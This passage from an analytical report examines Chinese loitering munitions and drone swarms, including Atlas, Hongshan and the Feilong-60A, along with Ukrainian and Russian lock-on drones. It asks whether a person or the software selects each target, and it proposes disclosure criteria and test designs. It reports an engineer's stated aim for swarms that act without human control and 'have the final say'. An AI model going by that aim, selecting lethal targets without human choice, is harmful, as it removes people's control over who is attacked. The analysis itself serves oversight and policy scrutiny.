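The first is "permanent". A munition that flies for half an hour without contact and then sends back a picture for approval also lacks a permanent link. Cheng gave the Feilong-60A a control radius of over 100 kilometres, and Roukoz puts its range at about 100 kilometres. If the control radius is the distance at which operators can command the munition, they can reach it anywhere within its range unless the enemy jams the link.

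The second is "assignment". Suppose an operator marks two of three trucks on a road and the software sends the nearer munition to each. The software assigned the targets, but the operator selected them. If the software had also found the trucks and drawn up the list, sending the nearer munition to each would be part of how the machine selected its targets.

The type of sensor also matters, because an operator who had to approve a target from a radar return would know much less about it than one who saw a picture. Roukoz mentions both millimetre-wave radar and electro-optical cameras.

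Roukoz gives no test results for the Feilong-60A, and calls it "semi-autonomous" in one place but describes a high degree of onboard decision-making in another. The weapon probably offers class assignment in at least one mode, since firing a salvo into a suspected area would make little sense otherwise. It may well have another mode in which an operator approves or marks each target.

### Independent of what?

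The Chinese word translated as "autonomous" in Ben's remarks is 自主, which means acting on one's own. Makers also use it for products developed without foreign help, so it is unclear from the word alone whether a weapon can operate without human help or was developed without foreign help.

Fu (2026) uses a similar expression in a *Science and Technology Daily* report on the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a state-owned missile maker, published on the eve of the December 2026 Zhuhai show. Fu calls CASIC's new CM-501X/M loitering munition an "aerial hunter" that can fight independently or attack in coordination with others. "Fight independently" (独立作战) could mean that the munition finds and attacks targets unaided, or only that it can fight without other munitions. Fu uses the same expression for the HQ-17AE/G, a crewed air-defence vehicle that can fight without other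 vehicles or plug into a larger network.

The maker of the Loong M9 promises "autonomous decision-making" more directly. According to Army Recognition's *China unveils Loong M9 long-range loitering munition with 1,600 km strike range* (2026), the aircraft can also navigate without satellites and use onboard systems to recognise targets. It cruises at about 190 kilometres an hour, so a flight to its maximum range takes more than eight hours.

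Over that distance, who selects the target depends more on the kind of target than on the adjective. An officer could pick out a fuel depot on a satellite photograph before launch, and the software would only have to recognise it on arrival eight hours later. This would be object designation. A truck would have driven away by then, so to hit one, the weapon would need either a long-distance link to an operator or permission to choose a truck itself.

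### An add-on module

Xuzhou Shuotai Technology offers a much smaller product, the V-4100 vision module. The company says the module has "autonomous target recognition" and fits a ten-inch quadcopter for "AI visual strike", as quoted by Hosford (2026) in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The quadcopter is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera.

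With a pilot already watching, the module could do several different jobs:

- It could draw boxes around vehicles in the picture while the pilot chooses one and flies the drone into it.
- It could follow a vehicle that the pilot has marked and steer the last few hundred metres. Both this and the boxes would be object designation.
- It could propose a vehicle and wait for the pilot to accept it, which would be approval.
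- It could attack the first vehicle that matches a stored class, which would be class assignment.

"Autonomous target recognition" fairly describes the software in every case except perhaps the second, where a tracker can follow an object without recognizing it. The quoted claim includes no recall figure, false-alarm rate or list of target classes.

Hosford later refers to "AI target selection" as one of the overtly military goods on offer, apparently meaning this module. That term implies that the product chooses what to hit, but the company's quoted claim is about recognition, which might only involve drawing boxes around objects.

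Hosford considers Shuotai a relatively small firm that is probably looking for military contracts, which gives it a reason to make bold claims. Hosford also argues that such claims from civilian firms make those of the large state companies somewhat more credible. The civilian firms' claims do show that many firms expect a market for this software. But they are untested, so they are poor evidence for the state companies' claims, which are also untested, especially if the firms are bidding for the same customer.

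### Software that plans the strike

Some products on sale choose targets before a munition gets near them. One is Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System, software for command posts. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that in a recent People's Liberation Army exercise, the system sent out drones and used their live data to model the battlefield and track targets. It then drew up strike plans, passed firing data to the weapons and carried out follow-up strikes. A video at Norinco's stand at the 2024 Zhuhai show presented almost all of these steps as autonomous, but not the commands to fire.

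This claim is more useful than most because it names a step that stays with a person, and it implies that the step is approval. An officer can refuse to fire, but if the system's plan leaves out the middle truck, the officer can't add it by approving or rejecting the plan.

How much control the approval gives the officer depends on what one command covers. If each command releases one weapon at one object, and the officer sees that object first, the officer can reject it. If one command releases a plan with 40 targets and the officer has two minutes to read it, that leaves three seconds per target. The same problem applies to follow-up strikes, which may need separate approval or may be covered by the approval of the first strike.

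Hongshan, from the CASC subsidiary Aerospace Times Feihong Technology, is a similar system. The company showed the first version in 2024 with a display of drones flying together. Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* that the new version can connect different types of drones, ground vehicles and boats. It combines their reconnaissance, simulates the battle, generates strike plans with AI and assesses the results.

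A strike plan can fit any of the arrangements. "Munition 7 hits the middle truck" gives an officer a particular object to check. This is object designation if the officer put that truck into the plan, but if the software put it there, the officer is approving a proposal. "Munitions 5 to 10 hit vehicles on this road" is class assignment, whatever the rank of the person who signs it. Liang does not report which kind of plan Hongshan produces or who signs it.

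For the air show, the company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away, over satellite and drone links. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator whom Liang interviewed, said that the remote end must be able to make decisions autonomously to compensate for satellite delays. Such delays are a good reason to let software steer, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so it takes about half a second for an operator to receive a picture and send a reply. The trucks in the earlier convoy move only 5 metres in that time, so an operator in Zhuhai could still mark the right one.

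Hongshan is also supposed to refine its coordination strategies with data from past confrontations. If those strategies include the order in which it attacks targets, an officer familiar with an earlier version may not know how the current one ranks them.

The company promises "traceability", which could mean that the system records who marked or approved each object and when, or only where each drone flew. After a strike, the first kind of record would settle most questions about target selection.

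Summaries in other languages can make such products sound more autonomous than the original reports do. OECD's *Chinese Firm Showcases AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Drone Swarms* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, links to Chinese articles, one of which has a much plainer headline about the company displaying its full range of drones and integrated solutions.

### The Blowfish dispute

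In 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, told a conference in Washington that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of autonomy, including lethal targeted strikes. His published remarks did not name a model, but journalists connected them with the Blowfish, a small unmanned helicopter made by Ziyan.

Asia Times' *Is China exporting killer robots to Mideast* (2019) showed a picture of the Blowfish A3, a drone that can carry a machine gun. It relayed a report that Esper's remarks were the first time a senior American defence official had acknowledged Chinese sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". Esper had described what the sellers advertised, not what the drones could do. Futurism's *China selling autonomous killer drones* went further, calling the A3s "killbots" and announcing the era of killer robots.

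The technical descriptions of the Blowfish are more modest and concern flight functions. According to an Army Recognition article on the A3, the helicopters in a swarm communicate with each other to keep formation and can still fly together without colliding if they lose the signal from the ground. Army Recognition also reports that an earlier model has a manual and an "autonomous" mode and can take off and land automatically.

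Ziyan promoted its Blowfish A2 helicopter as a weapon. In April 2019, the company sent Global Times a video in which the helicopter drops four bombs that explode a few metres above the target. A representative said that armed forces or other customers in four unnamed countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa were operating the company's combat-ready helicopters. In describing the video, the newspaper did not explain how the target was chosen.

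Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about the word "autonomous". A helicopter that flies itself to coordinates and bombs them carries out an autonomous strike in one sense, even if a person chose the coordinates. The public descriptions support the claim that Ziyan sold an armed helicopter with autonomous flight, but they don't establish that the helicopter could choose its own targets.

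### Patents and tenders

Tenders and patents give some idea of what the Chinese military wants for itself, whereas advertising is aimed at foreign buyers. In October 2025, Baptista and Potkin of Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, which TechCentral republished as *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare*. Two dozen of the tenders and patents show the military trying to put AI into drones so that they can recognise and track targets and work together in formation "with little human intervention".

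Recognising and tracking are compatible with all four arrangements, because a weapon needs tracking software whether an operator marks the truck or the weapon selects it. The phrase about human intervention is also ambiguous. It may apply to the whole list or only to flying in formation, which swarms of display drones can also do.

Reuters could not establish whether all of the products had been built, and cautioned that patents do not necessarily indicate working technology. An inventor can patent a method after testing it only on a computer, or before testing it at all. Patent lawyers also tend to claim as much as an examiner will allow, so a patent may cover uses that nobody intends to develop.

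A tender is better evidence of what an army wants, because somebody has set aside money for it, but it does little to show what the army has. In November 2024, for instance, the Chinese military asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone delivered them.

The documents cover very different tasks. Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent on using the Chinese language model DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. That task is defensive, and there are usually fewer civilians in the air than on the ground. The military's Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent on detecting targets in remote-sensing images, such as satellite images. Neither filing is evidence that a loitering munition can choose between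 trucks.

Some claims in the review are about speed. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. That would give planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which seems very fast for people who have to consider terrain and the positions of forces, so the comparison may oversimplify human planning.

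Reuters notes that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep human control over weapons. The two dozen documents neither contradict nor confirm that promise. Designers could add a step requiring an operator's approval to most of this software, and could later remove it. The defence ministry, Norinco, and the universities and companies that filed the patents did not respond to Reuters' questions about their use of AI.

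### CETC assesses its own field

In September 2026, an institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC published an unusually critical account of Chinese drone swarms. The Nanjing engineers who wrote that operators usually have to step in also work for CETC. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises the institute's article. The institute warns readers not to be impressed by hundreds of drones flying together. It complains of overlapping projects, redundant development and too much attention to hype, and wants more testing and realistic drills.

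CETC describes China's technology for sensing with several drones at once as mature, and says that a swarm can screen targets autonomously, identify camouflage and determine positions precisely. It concedes that awareness of small targets in cluttered surroundings still needs improvement.

That concession applies to many targets, since even a truck looks small from far away and clutter surrounds most trucks in a war. Flying closer makes the truck larger in the image but leaves a person less time to check it.

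"Screening" is also a vague term. Software that discards buses and tractors has screened the targets, whether it then shows an operator three trucks, shows only one, or attacks without the operator's approval.

CETC adds that swarms of identical drones are well developed, while mixed swarms remain difficult. This weakens the claim about multi-drone sensing, because identical drones probably make many of the same recognition mistakes. Different viewing angles should help against camouflage that works only from one side, but CETC gives no figures for how much.

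The criticism is more credible than the praise, since a company seldom gains by admitting that its technology has trouble with clutter. But CETC is a major developer of swarms, so its complaint about redundant projects is partly a complaint about competitors. Liang's article also mentions the Atlas swarm system, which state television demonstrated in March 2026, so the same article contains both CETC's warning about spectacle and publicity for such systems.

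### What a maker would have to disclose

A maker could remove most of the ambiguity without publishing its software. These details would help to distinguish a weapon that strikes what a person chose from one that makes the choice itself:

| Detail | Sign that a person selects | Sign that software selects |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's task between detection and impact | Marking one object | Accepting the only proposal, or no task at all |
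| The operator's view | A wide picture with all the candidates | One close-up, or a map without pictures |
| What one command to fire covers | One object that the operator has examined | A plan, an area or a type of target |
| Loss of the link before anyone has marked a target | The weapon gives up the attack | It keeps searching and attacks what it finds |
| Loss of the lock | The weapon waits for a person to confirm the object | It attacks the best match |
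| Changes of target within a swarm | Only between objects that people have marked | To any object of the right type |

A buyer would also need to know which of these behaviours are settings it can change. A seller can truthfully say a weapon has a human in the loop if it leaves the factory that way, even if the buyer can switch off the approval step. A brochure may also advertise a fully autonomous mode that the buyer's own rules forbid.

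Accuracy figures would be welcome too, but they would not reveal which arrangement a weapon uses.

Makers have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that a munition aborts its attack when it loses its link would know what jamming could achieve. The operator's task is much less sensitive, since an enemy gains little from knowing that someone marks the target on a screen. Norinco has disclosed this about the Feilong-30 in a newspaper interview and could do the same for the Feilong-60A.

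## Swarm strikes shown on Chinese state television

In 2026 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), aired films of two swarm munition tests. The films show equipment working, which a brochure or a patent cannot. In the March film, an engineer says the swarm has found its target by itself, and a drone then hits the target. The January film featured more than 200 drones under one operator, but its claims are mostly about flying and searching.

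### The Atlas film

CETC's Atlas system consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the 79-second version for foreign broadcasters, dated 25 March, shows a test of Atlas on a range with three similar-looking targets. According to the script, Atlas scouted the area, "autonomously identified the command vehicle" among the targets, opened its launcher and sent out drones, which locked on in mid-air and struck. Zhang Wei, an engineer, says in the film that the swarm has identified the vehicle and that an autonomous strike comes next. The film then shows footage from a drone's camera as the drone closes in.

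Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so launching them all takes almost two and a half minutes. One technician can reportedly manage 96 drones, the load of two vehicles. But Zhang talks about one drone locking on, and CCTV Military describes a single hit, so the film is not evidence that dozens of drones can attack at once. It shows the swarm as a group mainly in formation flight, and the last shot is an animation.

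### What people had already settled

The film comes from a longer programme in a series called *Unmanned Competition*. The Chinese text from CCTV's defence channel states that the swarm's main task was to strike the command vehicle among the three targets. Somebody had therefore chosen the type of target before the search began, and people had settled other things too:

| Step | What people had fixed | What CCTV leaves open |
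|---|---|---|
| Preparing the range | The area, the number of targets and where they stood | Whether the software had their positions |
| Setting the task | "Command vehicle" as the thing to attack | Whether the operator entered a type, a picture of one object or a location |
| Scouting | Probably which drones to send first | Which aircraft did the scouting |
| Identification | Which of the three objects counted as the command vehicle | What set it apart, and whether anyone confirmed the result |
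| Launch | The position of the launcher and its load | Whether a person gave the order after seeing the result |
| Lock-on and dive | Nothing that CCTV mentions | Whether a person marked the target or could call off the dive |

If the broadcast account is accurate, the demonstration was class assignment, since people set the area and the target type and the software found the object. But the range held only one command vehicle, and the people who set the task knew which object it was, so their order to hit "the command vehicle" was as specific as pointing at it. In a war, the same order could cover several vehicles or none.

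The software would have needed a rule for choosing between targets if there had been two command vehicles on the range, and if there had been none, it would have had to reject all three objects, which is a different task from picking the best match. Suppose it gave the command vehicle a score of 0.41 and the other two targets 0.22 and 0.18. A program that always attacks the highest-scoring target would have hit the command vehicle, and the film would look the same as if the score had been 0.95. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would not have attacked.

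The surroundings also made the task easier. One in three objects was the correct target, compared with five in a hundred on the civilian road in the earlier example, and CCTV mentions no other traffic. It also doesn't explain what distinguished the command vehicle from the other two targets. The difference could have been anything from an aerial to a painted mark. If the engineers trained the software on pictures of these same three objects, the test was little harder than scoring a detector on its own training images.

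"Command vehicle" is also only a type. CCTV uses the same Chinese term, 指控车, for the target and for Atlas's own command vehicle. Software that identified targets only by type could therefore select its own side's vehicle.

### The "designated target"

The fifth entry in the shot list that CCTV+ supplies to foreign editors is "Screen showing designated target". If an operator marked the vehicle on that screen, this would be object designation, and the software would at most have suggested the target.

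The phrase could also refer to the planners' task, which in a sense designated the target, or to a box the software may have drawn around it. Or whoever wrote the list may simply have wanted a word for the thing the drone was about to hit. Neither of the two Chinese texts has an equivalent of "designated" for the target. In FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English transcript of the longer programme, the word describes the strike zone. The phrase is therefore weak evidence either way.

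The second shot shows an operator "working", with no explanation of what the operator is doing. The operator could be marking a target, approving one or checking that the drones stay apart.

Zhang's announcement is more informative because it comes after the identification and before the strike, so the staff evidently knew what the software had chosen before the drone hit anything. They had also placed the targets, so they could tell whether the choice was right and could perhaps have stopped the attack and started again if it was wrong. The weapon may have waited for their approval, or they may have had only a veto, with the attack going ahead unless someone objected.

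Reports on other machines from the same series do mention a human confirmation step. *Unmanned Competition* also featured armed robot dogs called "wolves", according to EMSNow. Tom's Hardware reports that the wolves can identify targets autonomously but need human confirmation before a strike. Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* reports that they send information to human controllers after locking on. CCTV's texts on Atlas contain nothing similar. Atlas may have no confirmation step, or the producers may have left it out of a short film whose selling point was autonomy.

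### When did the identification happen?

The accounts disagree about when the target was identified. CCTV+ and CCTV Military put the identification before the launcher opened. In the FindTube transcript, the launcher is already open when the identification is announced. EurAsian Times (2026) reports that the drones launched first and then located the vehicle. We Are The Mighty, an American website about military life, says reconnaissance drones took off first, found the command vehicle "among the decoys" and passed on the targeting data.

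That last version would explain how the swarm could identify a target before the attack drones left, and CCTV says a crew can launch reconnaissance drones first. But the word "decoys" is not in the Chinese texts, which describe all three objects as similar in shape without saying that two of them imitated the third.

How much a person could have done depends on whether the vehicle was found before or after the attack drones launched. If scouts found it while the attack drones were still in their tubes, an operator could have had plenty of time to study the image. If an attack drone found it in flight, the operator may have had only seconds to do so.

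Scouting first creates a different problem, because the attack drone has to find the vehicle again with its own camera and from another angle. Suppose the three targets stand 20 metres apart in a line, and the scout's reported position for the middle one is off by 12 metres towards one of its neighbours. That neighbour is then only 8 metres from the reported position. A drone that locks onto the object of roughly the right shape nearest that position will hit the wrong target, even though the scout identified the right one. CCTV does not say how far apart the targets were or how accurate the reported positions were.

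### One hit and three targets

A program choosing at random among the three objects would pick the command vehicle one time in three. CCTV does not say how many attempts the crew made, how many failed or how often the software chose a wrong target.

Suppose a viewer initially thinks it equally likely that the software is right nine times in ten and that it is guessing. One success in a single attempt should raise the viewer's confidence that the software is right nine times in ten from 50% to 73%. But if the crew made five attempts and the producers broadcast a successful one, the same film should raise that confidence only to about 54%, because a guessing program would succeed at least once in five attempts 87% of the time.

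Chance is the least likely alternative to automatic recognition, because few engineers would build a weapon that guesses. The operator may have marked the vehicle, or the drone may have flown to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. Either method could succeed almost every time on a prepared range, so a hundred successful strikes would rule out guessing but would not show that the software had recognised anything.

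### Two hundred drones and one soldier

The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology tested the larger swarm. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, date the broadcast to 20 January. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, relays CCTV's claim that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at once from several vehicles.

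Most of the details concern flight and coordination. The drones can fly in formation and divide tasks among themselves, with some scouting, some jamming or acting as decoys, and others attacking. Each drone can reportedly switch between tasks. Researchers monitored many drones on a screen. Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at the university, said that every drone carries an "intelligent algorithm" and that the drones reach agreement through "autonomous negotiation". The drones had trained in simulators and in real flights.

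The coverage contains almost nothing about target recognition. Rediff relays the claim that such swarms can scout and strike several targets at once, but gives no target types, number of objects found, or hits or misses. Morris and colleagues likewise emphasise single-soldier control, rapid launch, task allocation and role switching. After a drone switches from scouting to striking, a person or a program still has to choose its target.

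Even the number of drones was not new, as Ma (2018), in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, reported that China had set a record in 2017 by flying 200 fixed-wing drones together. DroneXL (2026) calls the new test a technical milestone, citing mass coordination at a scale that American systems have not publicly matched. That is a sensible reading of what CCTV broadcast, and it doesn't depend on the swarm recognising anything.

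One soldier could not fly 200 drones by hand, but could still choose their targets if given enough time for each. The phrase "one operator" is therefore weak evidence of who selects the targets unless the makers also reveal how many targets the swarm attacks and how quickly.

Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that the drones cooperate even after losing communication with their operator. Xiang made the narrower claim that the university had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference, and that drones using it could still plan their routes and carry out a "swarm coverage search". In a coverage search, the drones divide up an area so that together their cameras sweep all of it. Drones that navigate well enough to cover the whole area can still miss every truck in it if they fail to recognize them.

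The interference also may not have cut off all contact. The drones negotiate with each other over radio links, so at least some of those links presumably kept working. The university could have jammed the connection to the operator, the satellite navigation or only some of the frequencies. Xiang's reported remarks cover the search but not what an attack drone does when it finds a likely target and cannot reach the operator. The software might then have to make the choice alone.

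### From aims to abilities

Several foreign reports give the impression that no human picked the target on the Atlas range. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *China Demonstrates Autonomous AI Drone Swarm for Military Operations* (2026) says the drones autonomously carry out reconnaissance, jamming and attack missions. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* says Atlas "allegedly controlled everything". Army Recognition describes a complete "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and a shift towards operational use. But it also says Atlas found the "intended command vehicle", which implies that people had intended a particular target.

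These reports had some basis, since Zhang did announce that the identification and the strike were autonomous. But the announcement covers what happened after people had set the task, and it does not rule out that an operator confirmed the result.

The larger change of meaning concerns operation without any signal. Hosford quotes CETC's engineers as claiming that the drones can complete a mission together with "zero signal" and operate "without human controls". In the Chinese text from CCTV's defence channel, Zhang lists three directions for development. The goal (目标) of the first is for drones to understand their companions' intentions so well that they know how to finish the task together even with no signal. The second is navigation without satellites. The third is large-scale full autonomy, in which mixed groups in the air, on land and on water act without human control and, as Zhang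 puts it, have the final say themselves.

Zhang uses the word "goal" only for the first item, so a reader could take the last item as a description of Atlas. That reading is unlikely to be right, because Atlas consists of aerial drones and crewed vehicles, and the same programme compares the Atlas operator to someone holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. The FindTube transcript also translates full autonomy as something to achieve "ultimately". Abdullahi's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* correctly reports coordination without communication as a goal.

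Zhang's list is still important evidence of intent, because an engineer on the project told a national audience that the aim is for machines to make the final decisions, and did not exclude the choice of target.

### A test that would settle it

Unless the footage is fake, the staged demonstrations show that CETC has a working launcher, that its drones can fly in groups, and that one of them can hit an apparently stationary object on a prepared range. The January broadcast makes it credible that one person can supervise a very large swarm. It would take repeated trials and a record of the operator's actions to establish how often the software recognises the right object and whether a person chose it.

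CETC once announced a contest that was close to a proper recognition test. Ma describes the contest, planned for June 2018, in which swarms had to search an area containing real and false targets, without satellite navigation or human intervention from take-off to landing. Teams would lose points for hitting a false target. The announcement preceded the contest and so had no results, but the penalty alone makes the design more demanding than the Atlas film, which gives no information about wrong choices.

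To test Atlas, referees from outside the company could place the targets without giving their positions to the crew or the software, and move them before every run. They would fix the number of runs in advance and publish all the results. Five correct choices out of five would be strong evidence against guessing among three targets, which would produce that result only about 0.4% of the time, but software that is right just 55% of the time would produce it in about one series out of twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the software is right at least nine times in ten would take 29 runs without a mistake. Showing with the same confidence that it wrongly attacks at most one time in ten when there is no command vehicle on the range would take another 29 runs without an attack. These figures would apply only to the terrain and weather of the test.

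Finding out who selects the target requires a different set-up. The referees could put two identical command vehicles on the range and tell the operator that a scout has seen officers enter the left one, or in other runs the right one, without entering this information into the software. The operator would then use Atlas as a crew would in service. If the drone nearly always hit the vehicle the operator had been told about, the operator would be selecting the target, but if it hit that vehicle only about half the time, the operator's decision would be making no difference. Some runs should cut the radio link before the operator can mark or approve anything, to see whether the drone breaks off the attack or hits a vehicle anyway.

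Even researchers who specialise in testing swarms lack an agreed method. In *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) complain of unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated techniques. Their overview of possible indicators includes false tracks, whether the swarm correctly identifies a target's type and side, and the share of targets destroyed, but none for whether a person or the software chose the target. A timestamped log of the operator's inputs would provide one.

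## Recognition and lock-on in the war in Ukraine

No public report documents a Chinese loitering munition recognising a target on its own in combat. The closest case is in Sudan. Images from 6 May 2025 show 13 delta-winged attack drones near Nyala Airport, which the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces control. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab judged them to be one of two Chinese models. Two other experts could not confirm the maker, according to the Reuters report *Long-range 'kamikaze' drones near RSF base could worsen Sudan conflict* (TimesLIVE, 2025). Companies in Russia and Iran build similar aircraft.

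The drones were gone from Nyala by 9 May, when a week of drone attacks on Port Sudan ended. Port Sudan is about 1,600 kilometres from Nyala, within the drones' estimated range. But even if the drones were Chinese and flew to Port Sudan, they may not have used target recognition, because a drone can hit a fuel depot by flying to its coordinates. In February 2026 the Yale lab reported at least 85 more objects at Nyala that looked like loitering munitions. Sudan Tribune's *Yale lab identifies dozens of suicide drones in RSF-controlled Nyala* (2026) describes them as similar to the Shahed, an Iranian design.

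The reports about Iran concern deliveries, not strikes. An unnamed intelligence official told Middle East Eye that Beijing had sent Iran loitering munitions. An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) argues that Iran builds its own drones and doesn't need complete Chinese ones, though some components may be Chinese.

Combat evidence therefore has to come from other countries' weapons, and most of it comes from Ukraine. Russia's Lancet-3 is close in size to the CH-901. It weighs 12 kilograms and can fly for 40 minutes, according to Bode and Watts, and it sends back video. Its software is different, so its results are weak evidence of how often a Chinese weapon would succeed. They are more useful as a guide to what goes wrong under real smoke, camouflage and jamming.

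### Marking a target before the link fails

Many of Ukraine's strike drones are first-person-view drones. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link during the final approach, so Ukrainian companies sell small modules that can fly the drone the rest of the way without the pilot. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes several of these modules. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and drone makers.

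With the widely used VGI-9 module, the pilot flies to the area, looks for a target and confirms it by sight. The pilot then switches on the lock, and the drone dives at the chosen point without further input. If the link still works, the pilot can shift the point of impact slightly. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a similar system. The pilot finds a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square closes around it. One program then follows the truck while another flies the drone.

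Both are object designation. A pilot who knew about the shells could put the red square around the middle truck of the three. Russian developers describe their Tyuvik attack drone in much the same way, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), published by the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank. The developers say that operators determine the target and the drone completes the strike.

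A third Ukrainian product, ZIR, is harder to classify. Its software finds targets itself and can lock on from a kilometre away. This is still object designation if the software draws boxes around several vehicles and the pilot picks one, but it is class assignment if the software locks onto whatever it finds first. The company wants to reach full autonomy and describes missions in which a drone without communications would find and attack targets within a set zone. The software can identify infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars, among other objects. A weapon might need to recognise civilian cars to ignore them, but this ability would also let it attack them.

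CSIS found that Ukrainian forces still leave the decision to attack to people, and that the modules in use were limited to basic recognition and tracking.

TWZ, an American defence website, thought the drones in two early Ukrainian videos might only have been using an autopilot to hold their course after the link failed. One of the targets was a parked car, which a drone already pointed at it would hit whether or not its software had detected it. Only a moving target would reveal the difference.

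### Lock-on ranges and hit rates

Almost all the published numbers come from people who make or use the systems:

| Measure | Reported figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Range of target recognition | 300 metres at first, later 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 in the best conditions | CSIS, from its interviews |
| Recognition with the cameras on first-person-view drones | Fails at 500 metres | A Ukrainian drone maker in May 2025, cited by Stepanenko |
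| Successful strikes without the function | 10–20% overall, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Operators and others interviewed by CSIS |
| Successful strikes with the function | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees, CSIS |

The first two rows conflict. Cameras may explain part of the difference, because a cheap camera with a wide view reduces a distant vehicle to a few pixels. The manufacturer Stepanenko quoted had been testing such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". It worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it, and the drones had trouble following moving vehicles. This account deserves some weight because a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a technology it is developing.

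A longer lock-on range lets the pilot mark a vehicle before the drone reaches the jamming around it, but it also lengthens the time during which people may be unable to call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36 seconds.

The hit rates of 70–80% are impressive if they are right. CSIS concludes that the function makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits an unaided rate of about 20%. The gain would be seven- or eightfold from an unaided rate of 10%, but at most 2.7-fold for a highly skilled pilot. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the 70–80% figure, but some of those companies sell the modules.

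The success rate also depends on which flights people count. If a unit launches 100 drones with the function, jamming, crashes and bad weather might stop 40 before the pilot sees a target. If the other 60 lock on and 45 of them hit, the success rate is 75% for drones that locked on but 45% for all those launched. When the unaided rate covers every launch and the assisted rate covers only lock-ons, the comparison makes the software look better than it is.

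A hit rate also does not distinguish between types of failure. If the pilot selects the middle truck, a drone that loses it and crashes in a field counts as a miss. So does a drone that switches to the rear truck and destroys it, although only this drone has replaced the pilot's choice with another target.

These figures describe 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the software has probably improved since. In June 2025 Stepanenko wrote that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Both had turned to a simpler way around jamming, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and can steer until impact. This counts against the claim that jamming forces armies to give up human control, although cables would be awkward for a swarm of 48 drones.

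### The Lancet's lock

In October 2023 a Russian video showed a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian rocket launcher near Toretsk. Russian Telegram channels pointed to the words "target acquired" on the screen, and The EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* reported that the drone had identified and struck its target without human intervention.

Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes the same video in more detail. The operator first keeps the launcher inside a large square. A green border then appears around it, followed by the message, and the crosshair stays on the launcher until the strike. By this account, a person had pointed the camera at one object before the software did anything visible. This is object designation, and the message probably meant that the tracker had started following the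 launcher.

Stepanenko describes footage published a few months later, in late January 2024, in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The software may have lost the vehicle and locked onto the debris during re-acquisition, or the lock may have drifted gradually from one to the other. In either case, the weapon hit something other than the vehicle the operator had chosen. The same failure could have caused it to hit a civilian vehicle, such as a bus.

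In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the "target locked" message had disappeared from about two weeks of new Lancet videos. He concluded that the makers had released the software too early and withdrawn it. According to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, three specialists found this plausible, but one of them doubted that it could be independently confirmed. Whoever published the videos could also have chosen clips without the box or hidden it. Breaking Defense adds that viewers can't tell from video alone whether the box was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator.

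Released footage is a poor basis for a failure rate because armies publish their successes, and some of those are doubtful. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a British think tank's report in which a Ukrainian officer had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online while it remained intact. One Lancet hitting debris shows that the lock can move, but not how often.

The display later returned with the names of vehicles in place of the general message. SOFX, an American site about special operations, mentions the Leopard 2 tank and the 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun and suggests that the drone may now be better at selecting targets by itself. But naming a vehicle only classifies it, and if the operator has already framed the vehicle, the software is labelling a person's choice. SOFX also reports that scout drones still spot the target first and that the Lancet is then directed to it,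 which suggests object designation.

Both armies use the Gvozdika, so the name doesn't show whose vehicle it is. A collection of clips with correct names also doesn't show how often the names are right, because nobody outside Russia knows how many clips with wrong names the producers left out.

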